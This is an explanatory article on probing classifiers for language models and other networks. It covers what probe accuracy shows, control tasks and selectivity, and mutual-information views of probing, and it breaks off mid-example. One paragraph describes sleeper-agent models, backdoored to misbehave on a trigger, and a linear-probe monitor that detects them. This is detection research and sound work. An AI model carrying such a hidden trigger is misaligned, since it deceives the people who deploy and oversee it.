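# Decodable information versus knowledge a model actually uses

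## What a probe is and what its accuracy is taken to show

A probe is a small classifier or regression model that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger neural network to predict some property of what the network is processing, such as the part of speech of a word, the latitude of a city, or whether a sentence is true. Probing takes little compute and works on almost any network whose internals are open to inspection, so it has become a standard tool for studying language models. When a probe predicts well on fresh examples, people commonly conclude that the network has learned the property, and sometimes that the network knows it. This conclusion needs care, because a good score is consistent with several quite different situations inside the network, and people often use "encodes", "represents" and "knows" without distinguishing between those situations.

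### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it. The numbers a layer computes for a given input are its activations. A transformer language model, the design behind most current AI assistants, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a separate list, or vector, of activations for every token at every layer. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) looks for an internal map of the world in Llama-2 models, whose vectors each hold between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, depending on the size of the model.

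A transformer layer adds to these vectors and does not replace them. In their survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update, leaving out some rescaling, as

h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ. The attention term brings in information from other token positions. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small network with a nonlinear step in the middle) then processes each position separately, taking as input h′_ℓ, the vector after attention's contribution is added. The running vector is called the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so at any depth it is the sum of the token's starting vector and all the layers' contributions so far. This sum mixes information about the starting word, intermediate results and information for predicting the next token, without labels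 to separate them. Most of the probes discussed here take their input from this stream.

### The probe and its scores

For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes

p(y = 1 | h) = sigmoid(w · h + b)

where h is the activation vector, w is a vector of weights of the same length and b is a single number. The product w · h multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels. The network itself stays frozen throughout, so the probe cannot change what it measures. Seen geometrically, w is a direction in activation space, the probe direction, and the probe scores each activation by how far along that direction it lies.

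Logistic regression is the usual way to find w. A cruder way is to subtract the average activation of the false statements from the average activation of the true ones. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, call this a mass-mean probe. When the property is a number, such as a latitude, linear regression replaces logistic regression, usually with a penalty on large weights.

A nonlinear probe replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network. Gurnee and Tegmark's has the form W₂ ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, with 256 hidden units, where ReLU sets negative values to zero. A nonlinear probe can detect a property that holds when exactly one of two features is present, which a weighted sum cannot. It also has more capacity to compute the property itself. Because researchers disagree about which kind to prefer, *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) reports both. For some properties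 the choice makes little difference. For truth, *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) found that nonlinear probes did worse than linear ones.

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is the most common score. If half the examples are true, guessing gets 50%. AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen true example a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A probe can have a perfect AUROC but poor accuracy. Suppose that on a new dataset, again half true, the probe gives every true statement a probability of 0.9 and every false one 0.6. The ranking is perfect, but with the cut-off at 0.5 the probe labels everything true and its accuracy is 50%. *Phantom Paradoxes* (2026) uses AUROC to pick the best layer for reading truth in each of several models, and the chosen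 layers score between 0.977 and 0.990 on simple arithmetic statements.

For numerical properties, the usual score is R², the share of the variation in the target that the predictions account for. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the average. With the largest Llama-2 model, Gurnee and Tegmark got 0.911 for the coordinates of places around the world from a linear probe and 0.926 from a nonlinear one. For places within New York City, many of them obscure, the linear probe scored only 0.359.

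### One probe from start to finish

Marks and Tegmark wanted to know whether Llama-2 models have a direction for truth. In one experiment, they used 1,980 statements of the form "x is larger than y" and 1,980 of the form "x is smaller than y". Some are true and some, like "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", are false. They ran each statement through the model and saved one residual-stream vector, which in the 13-billion-parameter model came from layer 15 at the full stop.

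The probe reads the vector at the full stop, not at an earlier token. A model of this kind processes text from left to right, so the vector at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, and a vector from the middle of a sentence cannot reflect how the sentence ends. The last word is less suitable than the full stop because the largest differences between vectors there sometimes came from the word itself. For example, statements ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

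The result is a table with 3,960 rows, one per statement, and 5,120 columns, one per entry of the vector, plus a column of labels. Marks and Tegmark centred the data, fitted the probe on a random 80% of the rows and held out the rest. Only accuracy on data outside the training set is informative here, because the probe has 5,120 weights and just 3,168 training statements. With more weights than examples, a linear probe can nearly always fit its training labels perfectly, even if they are random.

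As a harder test, they took the probe, which they had trained only on comparisons of numbers, and applied it unchanged to statements about Spanish vocabulary, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'." It classified more than 95% of them correctly.

### Five claims that one score is used to support

It is tempting to read that 95% as the model knowing which statements are true. Between the score and that reading lie several claims, each stronger than the last:

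1. The input determines the property. Someone who knew enough could tell from the sentence alone whether it is true.
2. This type of probe can extract the property from the activations.
3. The network computed the property, and did not merely pass along an input from which the probe worked it out.
4. The network's behaviour depends on the property as its activations carry it.
5. The network knows whether the statement is true.

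*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) gives three reasons why raw accuracy does not establish the stronger claims on this list. A flexible probe can learn the task itself, probes can reach high accuracy even on networks with random weights, and a network may not use the information that a probe can decode.

It is easy to show that the input determines a property. The activations are a function of the input, so any probe that predicts the property from them shows that it can be predicted from the input, given whatever facts the network's weights supply. By the data-processing inequality, if Z depends on X only through Y, then Z carries no more information about X than Y does. Layers can therefore lose information about the input but cannot add any, though they can change how easily a simple probe extracts it. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*,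 illustrate this difference with a photograph of a lion and the same file printed as raw hexadecimal code. The code contains at least as much information as the picture, but a person looking at it would not recognize a lion.

A probe may be accurate only because simple features of the input predict the answer. If the numbers stop at ninety-nine, a sentence that begins "Ninety-eight is larger than" is nearly always true, so a probe could classify it correctly without any comparison of the two numbers. Adding "smaller than" statements removes this particular shortcut, since those that begin with ninety-eight are nearly always false. Researchers can check for shortcuts more generally by training a classifier on simple features of the input, without the network, and measuring its accuracy.

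Held-out accuracy is direct evidence of whether a probe can extract a property, with two qualifications. The probe may have reached its score by memorising, which researchers check by training it on random labels. It may also have extracted a different property from the one labelled. In the Spanish sentences, for example, truth correlates at 0.95 with the probability that the largest Llama-2 model assigns to the text. Marks and Tegmark trained a probe to detect probable text, and it also scored well on these sentences, but it did worse than chance on datasets where truth and probability are negatively correlated. They take this as evidence that the truth probes had found something more than plausibility.

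For some purposes, it is enough that a probe can extract the information. Barez and colleagues describe a monitor for "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears in the prompt. A linear probe separated triggered from untriggered inputs with an AUROC above 0.99. The probe can serve as an alarm even if no one knows whether the model uses the direction that the probe reads.

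A low score supports even less than a high one. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (Su and Zhang, 2026) gives three possible reasons for a low score: the activations may lack the property, the probe may be too weak, or the sample may be too small. Su and Zhang define decodability relative to a family of probes and a tolerated error, so a linear probe's failure is evidence only that linear probes can't decode the property to within that error. In their audit of a system that classifies drone activity, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.08 with the true motion. They calculated that they could not reliably have detected a correlation below about 0.6, so the result leaves open whether the activations contain information about the motion.

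Judging whether a trained network computed a property requires comparing probes on that network with probes on an untrained one. Alain and Bengio put probes into a small network for recognising handwritten digits before it had any training. A probe on the raw image had an error rate of 8%, while probes on the untrained network's random layers had error rates as low as 2%. Someone who saw only the second figure might well have concluded that the network had learned to recognise digits.

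Gurnee and Tegmark describe a subtler version of the problem. Suppose the model represents only which country a place is in, with one direction per country. A linear probe for latitude can then weight each direction by its country's latitude and place every city near the middle of its country. The map would be in the probe, which learned it from the labels. To test this, they trained probes with one country left out at a time. For the largest model, error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 on the missing countries, on a scale where random guessing gives 0.5. The probes put those countries in roughly the right position relative to the others but in the wrong absolute place. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has spatial features of its own. That seems about right, because the result is far better than random, but they note that a hierarchy of regions that ignores national borders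 could produce the same pattern.

A probe's accuracy, however high, does not show that the model's behaviour depends on the property. Su and Zhang prove this in two lines. Let the activations consist of two independent numbers, M and Z, and let the output be the sign of Z. A probe can read M perfectly, but changing M never changes the output. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a similar result in trained networks, where probes could decode three variables from small transformers trained on nested brackets, but the models used only one of them.

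Researchers can test whether a model uses the information a probe decodes by intervening on the activations and observing the output. They can remove the information, push the activations along the probe direction, or swap in activations from another input. These tests can reveal differences between probes with similar accuracy. Marks and Tegmark added probe directions to the activations of false statements and measured how far the model moved towards calling them true, where 0 meant no effect and 1 a complete shift. In the 13-billion-parameter model, logistic-regression and mass-mean probes trained on statements about cities had very similar accuracies on the Spanish statements, but the logistic-regression direction scored 0.13 on the intervention and the mass-mean direction 0.77.

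No standard experiment tests the last claim, because it depends partly on what counts as knowledge. It also depends on what the probe's direction represents. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and they say they cannot distinguish a direction for "true" from one for "commonly believed".

### Who claimed what

Alain and Bengio named the probe in 2016 and compared it to a thermometer. They mostly probed image classifiers for the categories the classifiers were learning to predict. In a 50-layer network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, probe error fell almost continuously, from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. There was little doubt that the network used this information, since its final layer has to read off the category. More generally, they asked only whether a given part of the model contained any information about a given factor.

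Language researchers had begun similar work a year earlier. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces it to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors. Probes of translation systems and sentence representations followed. These typically tested for properties such as tense or part of speech, which nobody had trained the network to output, so it was unclear whether the network used them. Belinkov writes that early work largely took the answer for granted. Some authors took good accuracy as a sign of a representation's "quality" and others of its "readability", often without defining either term. A few went further and took a successful linear probe to reveal features that the network uses.

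Research on truth probes continued the habit of describing decodable information as knowledge. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained a nonlinear probe on the activations of two language models and, as *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) describes, tested it on topics absent from its training data. This is a sound test of whether a probe can extract information about truth from the activations, but their paper's title, *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, attributes knowledge to the model.

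Gurnee and Tegmark state twice that decoding space and time from Llama-2 does not imply that the model uses what their probes decoded. They then looked for evidence of use, and found single neurons whose weights line up with the probe directions. They call these neurons very strong evidence that the model uses the features, which goes too far, since a neuron's activity can correlate with dates even if the model doesn't use it. Their appendix gives better evidence, from a small intervention. When they fixed one such neuron at different values, the smallest model changed its prediction of the decade in which a famous song, film or book came out.

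In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort evidence using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which separates association, intervention and counterfactuals. A probe's accuracy is evidence of association only. If activations predict that a model will refuse a request, that supports "refusal is decodable from this layer" but not "the model represents refusal here". Joshi and colleagues graded 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the method supports. This is partly a matter of word choice, because they graded the claims by their verbs, and many researchers write "encodes" when they mean only that a probe worked.

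## When the probe learns the task: control tasks and selectivity

A probe has its own weights, and training can store answers in them. If a part-of-speech probe gets nearly every word right, the activations may separate nouns from verbs, so that the probe only has to find the boundary. Or the activations may only identify each word, and the probe has learned from its training labels which words are nouns. Hewitt and Liang (2019) argue in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that if the activations preserve everything about the input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from them. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

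### How much a linear probe can fit

Researchers often favour linear probes because they seem too simple to learn much by themselves. In a space with thousands of dimensions, this is not so. Take d + 1 activation vectors in d dimensions, h_1 to h_{d+1}, and give each one a label y_i of +1 or −1, in any way at all. The probe fits the labels exactly if it has a w and b such that

w · h_i + b = y_i for every i from 1 to d + 1

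This is a system of d + 1 linear equations in d + 1 unknowns (b and the d entries of w). It has a solution for every choice of labels unless some w and b, not all zero, make the left-hand side zero at every point. All the points would then lie on one hyperplane, the higher-dimensional counterpart of a line in the plane. So a linear probe can fit any labelling of the points if they are in general position, which here means that no hyperplane contains them all.

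In the plane, for example, a line can separate any one of three points from the other two, unless all three lie on one line. This isn't always possible with four points. If they are the corners of a square, no line separates one diagonal pair from the other. The share of labellings a linear probe can fit falls gradually as points are added. With 2(d + 1) points, no d + 1 of them on a common hyperplane, it can still fit exactly half. For the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, where d is 5,120, this means a probe can fit any labelling of 5,121 statements and half the labellings of 10,242. Marks and Tegmark trained their truth probe on only 3,168 statements.

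Real activations may not be in general position, and a penalty on large weights also limits how much the probe can memorise, but it can still memorise a great deal.

Testing the probe on held-out data catches most of this memorization. If the labels have no pattern, what the probe memorized about the training examples won't help it on new ones. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports probes that sort the activations of 13 language models into three "evidence states", with accuracies between 0.69 and 0.91. When the labels were randomly shuffled, the same procedure averaged 0.332, about what guessing would give.

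However, this check can't show whether a probe memorises. When every example has its own random label, even a probe with unlimited memory scores at chance on new examples. The check would mainly reveal duplicated examples or a mistake in the evaluation. The control in *Cosine Misleads* (Zhang, Fang and Liang, 2026) has the same weakness, because it gives each of 191 multiple-choice questions a random answer letter. The paper reports that probes on five versions of a vision-language model beat this control by more than 25 percentage points at the activation that produces the answer. The least accurate of these probes scored 48.7%, so its control must have scored below 24%. That is no better than guessing among four letters, so subtracting the control was no different from subtracting chance.

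### Words that recur

A random label carries over to the test data if it is assigned to something that recurs there, as words often do. A part-of-speech probe that has memorised the tag for "the" will get "the" right in every new sentence. Entities can have the same effect. If most training statements about some city are false, a truth probe can learn to label statements about that city false, and it will often be right on held-out statements too.

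*Measuring Memorization Effect in Word-Level Neural Networks Probing* (2020) cites Arianna Bisazza and Clara Tump's finding that a probe could predict even a dummy random feature with high accuracy when the same words appeared in training and test data. The paper then measures this effect for part of speech in a Czech-to-English translation system. It splits the training sentences into two halves, trains the probe on one half, and compares the probe's test accuracy on words that occur only in that half with its accuracy on words that occur only in the other. If the probe has learned something general, the two accuracies should match.

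A nonlinear probe trained on 50 sentences with static word embeddings, which give a word the same vector in every sentence, scored 98.5% on words it had seen and 76.6% on words it had not. With 30,000 sentences the gap shrank to about 4 points. It disappeared only for a linear probe on context-dependent activations with the full training data (95.8% and 95.9%). One weakness of the method is that it never counts very common words, because they appear in both halves, and a probe has the most opportunity to memorise those words.

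An obvious remedy is to keep the words in the training and test sets separate. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, do this when they probe language models for how many times a letter occurs in a word. No word appears in more than one of their training, validation and test sets, and they argue that this makes a further control unnecessary. This does prevent the probe from looking up whole words, but language models often split a long word into several tokens, and different words can share a token. The probe normally reads the activation at the last token of such a word. If that token is "ness", a probe that had memorised its two s's would beat chance on words that were not in its training set. Their separate experiment on single tokens avoids this problem because no token recurs in it.

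Separating the vocabulary at all is hard for tasks that need whole sentences, because any two large sets of sentences share most of their common words, and the words unique to one set are mostly rare.

### Random labels for word types

Hewitt and Liang kept the overlap and measured how much a probe could gain from it. They trained probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model with two recurrent layers that read text in both directions. The training data was 39,832 sentences in which every word has one of 45 part-of-speech tags.

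To build the control task, they drew a random tag for each word type, meaning each distinct word as opposed to each occurrence of it. They drew the tags in proportion to their real frequencies, so common tags stayed common. Every occurrence of a word then got that word's tag regardless of context. If "dog" drew the tag for past-tense verbs, it was a past-tense verb in every sentence, in training and test alike. They trained a second probe of the same design on the same activations to predict these random tags, scored it on held-out sentences, and subtracted:

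selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

No rule of grammar predicts the random tags, so the probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. A probe that did this perfectly would correctly tag every test word that had occurred in training, plus some of the rest by chance.

They compared a linear probe with nonlinear probes that have one hidden layer (MLP-1) or two (MLP-2). By default each hidden layer had 1,000 units. They also tried narrow versions, in which everything has to pass through a bottleneck of 10 numbers. For a linear probe this means a weight matrix of rank 10. The results on ELMo's first layer, in per cent, were:

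| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP-1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP-1, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| MLP-2 | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| MLP-2, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

All six probes score within 0.3 points of each other on the real task, but their accuracy on the control task ranges from 64% to 93%. The default MLP-1 beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 on random ones, so its advantage on real tags may come from its greater capacity rather than from finding more information in ELMo. Even the linear probe learned enough random tags to label 71% of the test words correctly.

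Control accuracy measures how much a probe can memorise when memorising is the only option. With real labels there is a pattern to find, and the probe may rely on that instead, so the subtraction doesn't show that 26 points of the linear probe's accuracy are due to ELMo and the rest to the probe. *Measuring Memorization Effect* raises the related objection that a control task changes the distribution of the data, so its own method uses the real labels throughout.

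Selectivity also detects only memorisation, so Barez and colleagues go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". Gurnee and Tegmark worry that a model might represent only which country a place is in, while the probe learns each country's latitude. If a control task gave each place a random latitude, the probe would score nothing on held-out places, because those places do not appear in the training data. The probe would therefore be rated highly selective even though it had learned the latitudes itself.

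Hewitt and Liang found signs of a probe constructing distinctions in this way when they trained ten linear and ten MLP-1 probes and read through their errors. The MLP probes often tagged a singular name that ends in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as a plural proper noun. The linear probes made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang guess that the MLP learns one cue for plurals and another for proper nouns and combines them, which a linear probe is less able to do. The extra capacity also helped in some cases, since the MLPs were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment".

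The other task was predicting dependency edges, which link each word to the word it depends on grammatically, as an adjective depends on its noun. Random tags don't fit this task, so the control randomly assigns each word type one of three rules: always attach to itself, to the first word in the sentence, or to the last. MLP-1 did slightly better on the control (93.0%) than on real edges (92.3%), a selectivity of −0.7. A bilinear probe, which scores each pair of words by a weighted product of their activations, got 89.0% on real edges and 82.4% on the control, a selectivity of 6.6.

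### Limiting what a probe can memorise

The usual tools for preventing overfitting are designed to close the gap between training and test accuracy. They can fail to stop a probe from memorising words, because such a probe shows little gap when the same words appear in the test set. Hewitt and Liang therefore tried several limits on their probes and judged each limit by selectivity.

A small hidden layer worked best for part of speech. Cutting MLP-1 from 1,000 hidden units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points. The paper concludes that probes with hundreds of hidden units, which were common, are larger than they need to be. Training on less data also helped with part of speech, presumably because a general rule takes fewer examples to learn than thousands of separate word labels, but on dependency edges it reduced accuracy too much. Weight decay,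 a penalty on large weights, worked better on dependency edges. At the right strength, which took trial and error to find, it raised MLP-1's selectivity from −0.7 to 6.2, though accuracy fell from 92.3% to 90.5%.

Dropout, which randomly switches off some of the probe's input and hidden units during training, was the most popular method at the time, but it mostly failed to make the MLPs more selective. At a rate of 0.4, it lowered MLP-2's selectivity on part of speech from 4.2 to 3.4. Stopping training early made little difference on that task. However, early stopping did help the MLPs on dependency edges, and dropout raised the bilinear probe's selectivity from 6.6 to 16.7.

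Hewitt and Liang conclude that linear and bilinear probes are the safer default, since they were fairly selective without any such search. They accept that an MLP may be justified for predicting edges, where it was clearly more accurate. Some researchers instead argue for using the most accurate probe available, whatever its size.

### When the activations change too

Earlier studies had found that part-of-speech probes do better on ELMo's first layer than on its second, which suggests that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang's linear probes were also more accurate on the first layer, at 97.2% versus 96.6%. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 versus 26.0, because accuracy there was only 0.6 points lower on the real task but 6 points lower on the control task.

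They suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer because that layer is closer to the input. Word identity is a strong clue to part of speech, so a probe on the first layer can rely on it more. On this account, the second layer could represent parts of speech just as well, or better, and still yield a slightly less accurate probe. The comparison with an untrained version of the network supports this explanation, since a probe on the untrained network came within 0.3 points of the second layer's accuracy but had a selectivity of only 20.6. They also call the second layer more selective across all probes, but in their own results for the bilinear probe on dependency edges, selectivity is 6.7 for the first layer and 6.2 for the second.

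This argument works only because control accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe, which is hard to reconcile with Hewitt and Liang's statement that control tasks "can only be learned by the probe itself". Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this in *Probing via Prompting* by training probes on GPT-2, an early language model, and on a copy with random weights. If control accuracy depended only on the probe, it should be about the same on both networks. But it was lower on the random copy, falling from 69.6% to 45.7% for an MLP and from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear probe.

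A third method trains a short prefix of artificial tokens so that GPT-2 itself outputs the part of speech. Its control accuracy fell from 74.5% to 7.7%. On the trained network, this prompting method had the lowest selectivity of the three, at 19.8 points, compared with 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for the linear probe. But on the network with random weights, it learned almost nothing of the real task, scoring 13.1% where always choosing the most common tag would give 12.6%. The MLP reached 47.9%. Both checks aim to measure how much a probe learns by itself, yet prompting ranked worst on selectivity and best on the random-we 

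ights check. Selectivity seems most reliable for choosing between similar probes on the same activations. Across layers or models, a difference in selectivity may only mean that words are easier to identify in one than in the other.

A selectivity score taken on its own needs careful interpretation for the same reason. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) tracked selectivity at 19 points in the training of two Pythia language models. For two properties, the length of a word's dependency link and its depth in the sentence's grammatical tree, selectivity was negative at all 19. Both properties depend more on context than on the word, whereas the control labels depend only on which word it is, and that is easy to read from the residual stream. Selectivity for both properties still rose steadily during training,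 so a negative value does not mean that the activations lack the property.

Wang and colleagues also probed for statistics of short word sequences, using different sequences for training and testing. The control probe therefore could not rely on memorized answers, which left the control with no memorization to measure. It did worse than always guessing the average, which gives a negative R². Subtracting that negative number made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score.

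### Controls for current language models

Many later papers reuse the word-type control task. In *Probing LLMs for Joint Encoding of Linguistic Categories*, Starace, Papakostas and colleagues (2023) report 96% accuracy on part of speech and 63% on the control for an MLP probe on the language model RoBERTa. Their selectivity of 33 points is far above the 4.5 of Hewitt and Liang's default MLP, but the numbers are hardly comparable. They used 17 tags instead of 45, and they trained the control probe for only as many steps as the real task had needed, which may well be too few to memorise a vocabulary.

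*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) shows how a control can overturn a probing result. It probes six language models on a task about the colours of objects, and counts a prediction as correct if the right answer is among the probe's top ten. A nonlinear probe scored at least 0.82 on every model. On one Llama model, however, it scored 0.824 with real labels and 0.882 with control labels, and the control matched or beat the real probe on the other five models too. The task has only about eight colours, so a probe can score well by listing the common ones every time. This also makes the comparison poor evidence for the paper's further conclusion that no decoder it tried could recover the task from the activations, because a probe that did read the right colour could not score much higher than one that listed common colours.

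A control task can randomise labels over word types or anything else that recurs between training and test data and might be associated with a label. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, based theirs on position in a text. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B work through questions from 25 reasoning tasks step by step, and copied the activation at each token of the reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately. For Llama, about 17% of these activations made the model answer correctly. They then trained a linear probe to predict, from the activation alone, which activations would do so.

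Mehrafarin and Konstas kept all the activations from one question on the same side of the train-test split, so the probe could not do well by memorising questions. It could still exploit position. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often than later ones, so a probe that detected only position could beat chance. To measure this, they trained two control probes. The first predicted a random label shared by all activations at a given position, which it could do only by recovering the position. The second was trained on the real labels, shuffled among activations at the same position. This keeps each position's success rate but breaks the link between labels and individual activations.

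On Llama the real probe had an average AUROC of 0.836, against 0.615 for the control with one label per position and 0.552 for the control with shuffled labels. The activations reveal position to some extent, but knowing each position's success rate raises AUROC only about 0.05 above chance. Most of the real probe's score comes from telling apart activations at the same position. Some individual results were much worse than the averages. On a set of questions about causal judgement, the probe on Qwen reached only 0.524, slightly below the control with one label per position. Tokens such as "so" or "=" recur from question to question just as positions do, but neither control randomises labels by token, so a probe that had learned which tokens tend to succeed would beat both controls.

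## How much information a representation holds, and how easy it is to extract

Control tasks penalise probes that can learn a task on their own. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) argue instead that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can train, however large it is. They call Hewitt and Liang's distinction between finding linguistic structure and learning the task a false dichotomy, because the two are the same under the definition of information that Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues use. But this definition also implies that nearly all representations of a sentence hold the same amount of information, so the amount can't be used to compare them. Several later proposals therefore measure how easily a probe can extract the information.

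### Probing as estimating mutual information

The argument starts from entropy, Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty. For a property T with possible values t,

H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)

This is the average number of bits it takes to record T. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(T | R) is the uncertainty about T that remains for someone who knows the representation R and all the true probabilities. Mutual information is the difference:

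I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Pimentel and colleagues propose that a probe's purpose is to estimate this quantity. Nobody knows the true probabilities p(t | r), but a probe supplies an approximation, q(t | r). Its average loss on new data, the cross-entropy, is

H_q(T | R) = −E[log₂ q(t | r)]

Multiplying and dividing by p(t | r) inside the logarithm splits this into two parts:

H_q(T | R) = H(T | R) + E[KL(p(· | r) ‖ q(· | r))]

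The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative. The probe's loss is therefore never below H(T | R), and so

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

Every probe gives a lower bound on the mutual information between a representation and the property being predicted, and a probe with a lower loss gives a tighter bound. In one English dataset, for example, the part-of-speech tags have an entropy of 3.61 bits. The best probe tested on multilingual BERT, a transformer that reads a sentence in both directions, had a loss of 0.23 bits, so the activations hold at least roughly 3.38 bits of information about the tag.

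On this view, it is acceptable for a probe to memorise. If a probe lowers its loss on new sentences by memorising which tags go with which words, then the activations identify the word and the word is informative about the tag. Pimentel and colleagues ask why researchers should choose probes that are bad at memorising, when so much of learning a language is memorisation.

### The activations hold what the text holds

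By the data-processing inequality, activations cannot hold more information about T than the input text S does. They hold exactly as much if different texts always produce different activations. In that case the function f from text to activations has an inverse, and applying the inequality to the inverse gives

I(T;S) = I(T; f⁻¹(f(S))) ≤ I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T;S)

The first and last terms are the same, so all the terms are equal. Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT never gives two sentences the same activations. They call this a mild assumption because there are only countably many sentences and uncountably many vectors.

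*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a transformer that reads from left to right starts from random weights and trains for any finite number of steps, the probability that two different prompts produce the same final vector at their last token is zero. The squared distance between the two vectors is a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. It cannot be zero everywhere if at least one setting of the weights separates the two prompts, and the proof shows that such a setting exists. Random weights have zero probability of landing in a set with no volume, and the proof then shows that training steps cannot move them into such a set.

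Nikolaou and colleagues also checked about 5 billion pairs of prompts in real models and found no collisions. Their algorithm recovers a prompt from the activations at every position of one layer of GPT-2 Small. It guesses one token at a time, runs each guess through the model and keeps the token whose activation matches. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error, in an average of 28 seconds each.

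They conclude that when a probe fails, "it is not because the information is missing". This is right for any property that the text determines, but the theorem also applies to a network with random weights. If half the statements in a set are true and their wording determines which, an untrained transformer's activations hold a full bit about the truth of each, though nobody would call this knowledge. The differences that carry the information can also be tiny. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two prompts were 0.001 apart.

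### What BERT adds to a list of words

Pimentel and colleagues still wanted to know how much BERT offers beyond the identity of each word. They define a control function c that discards everything in the activation except which word it belongs to, and then looks up a fixed vector for that word. The gain is

G = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T | c(R)) − H(T | R)

Their stronger control used fastText, ready-made word vectors that ignore context. For each estimate, they trained 50 nonlinear probes and kept the one that did best on validation data. They did this in eleven languages.

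One task was to label the grammatical relation between two linked words, such as subject or object, which depends heavily on context. BERT's largest gain was in English, at 0.55 bits, or 12.2% of the labels' 4.48 bits of entropy. The gain was below 5% in five languages. For part of speech, the estimated gain was positive in five languages and negative in the other six, although a true gain cannot be negative. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the negative estimates to limited training data, which kept the probes on BERT from learning to extract all the information in the activations.

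The 12% figure has the same weakness. Their second control gave each word its own vector with no prior training. Both controls identify the word, so in theory they hold the same information and should produce the same gain. But the gain over the second control was 19.9% in English. In Tamil it was 33.7%, compared with 1.6% over fastText. These estimates therefore reflect both the information in the vectors and how quickly a probe can learn from them.

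With perfect probes, the gain would be the information that a sentence adds to a word. This depends on the language, so it would be the same for any network that gives different sentences different representations. Pimentel and colleagues accept this and recommend that future work measure ease of extraction. They don't define it, but they warn that counting a probe's layers is not an adequate measure, because even one hidden layer can represent very complicated functions if it has enough units. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that researchers still disagree about whether to use minimal probes or the most expressive ones available.

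### Usable information

Mutual information assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. To such an observer, an encrypted message is as informative as the plain text. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, instead restrict the observer to a family V of predictors. Each predictor f takes an input x, or ∅ for no input, and returns a probability distribution over Y. The definitions are

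H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

H_V(Y | ∅) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[∅](y)]

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

"inf" means the lowest loss that the family can reach or approach. The family must include the option of ignoring the input, so usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals mutual information. If V contains only linear regressions with a fixed amount of noise, usable information is proportional to R² times the variance of the target. So the R² that Gurnee and Tegmark reported for latitude and longitude measures usable information for a linear observer.

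A small example shows how this differs from mutual information. Suppose an activation X holds two bits, a and b, each from a fair coin toss, and Y is their XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. Anyone who knows a and b knows Y, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Let V be the linear probes sigmoid(w₁a + w₂b + c). Without the input, the best prediction is a probability of ½, so H_V(Y | ∅) is 1 bit. With the input, the scores that go into the sigmoid are:

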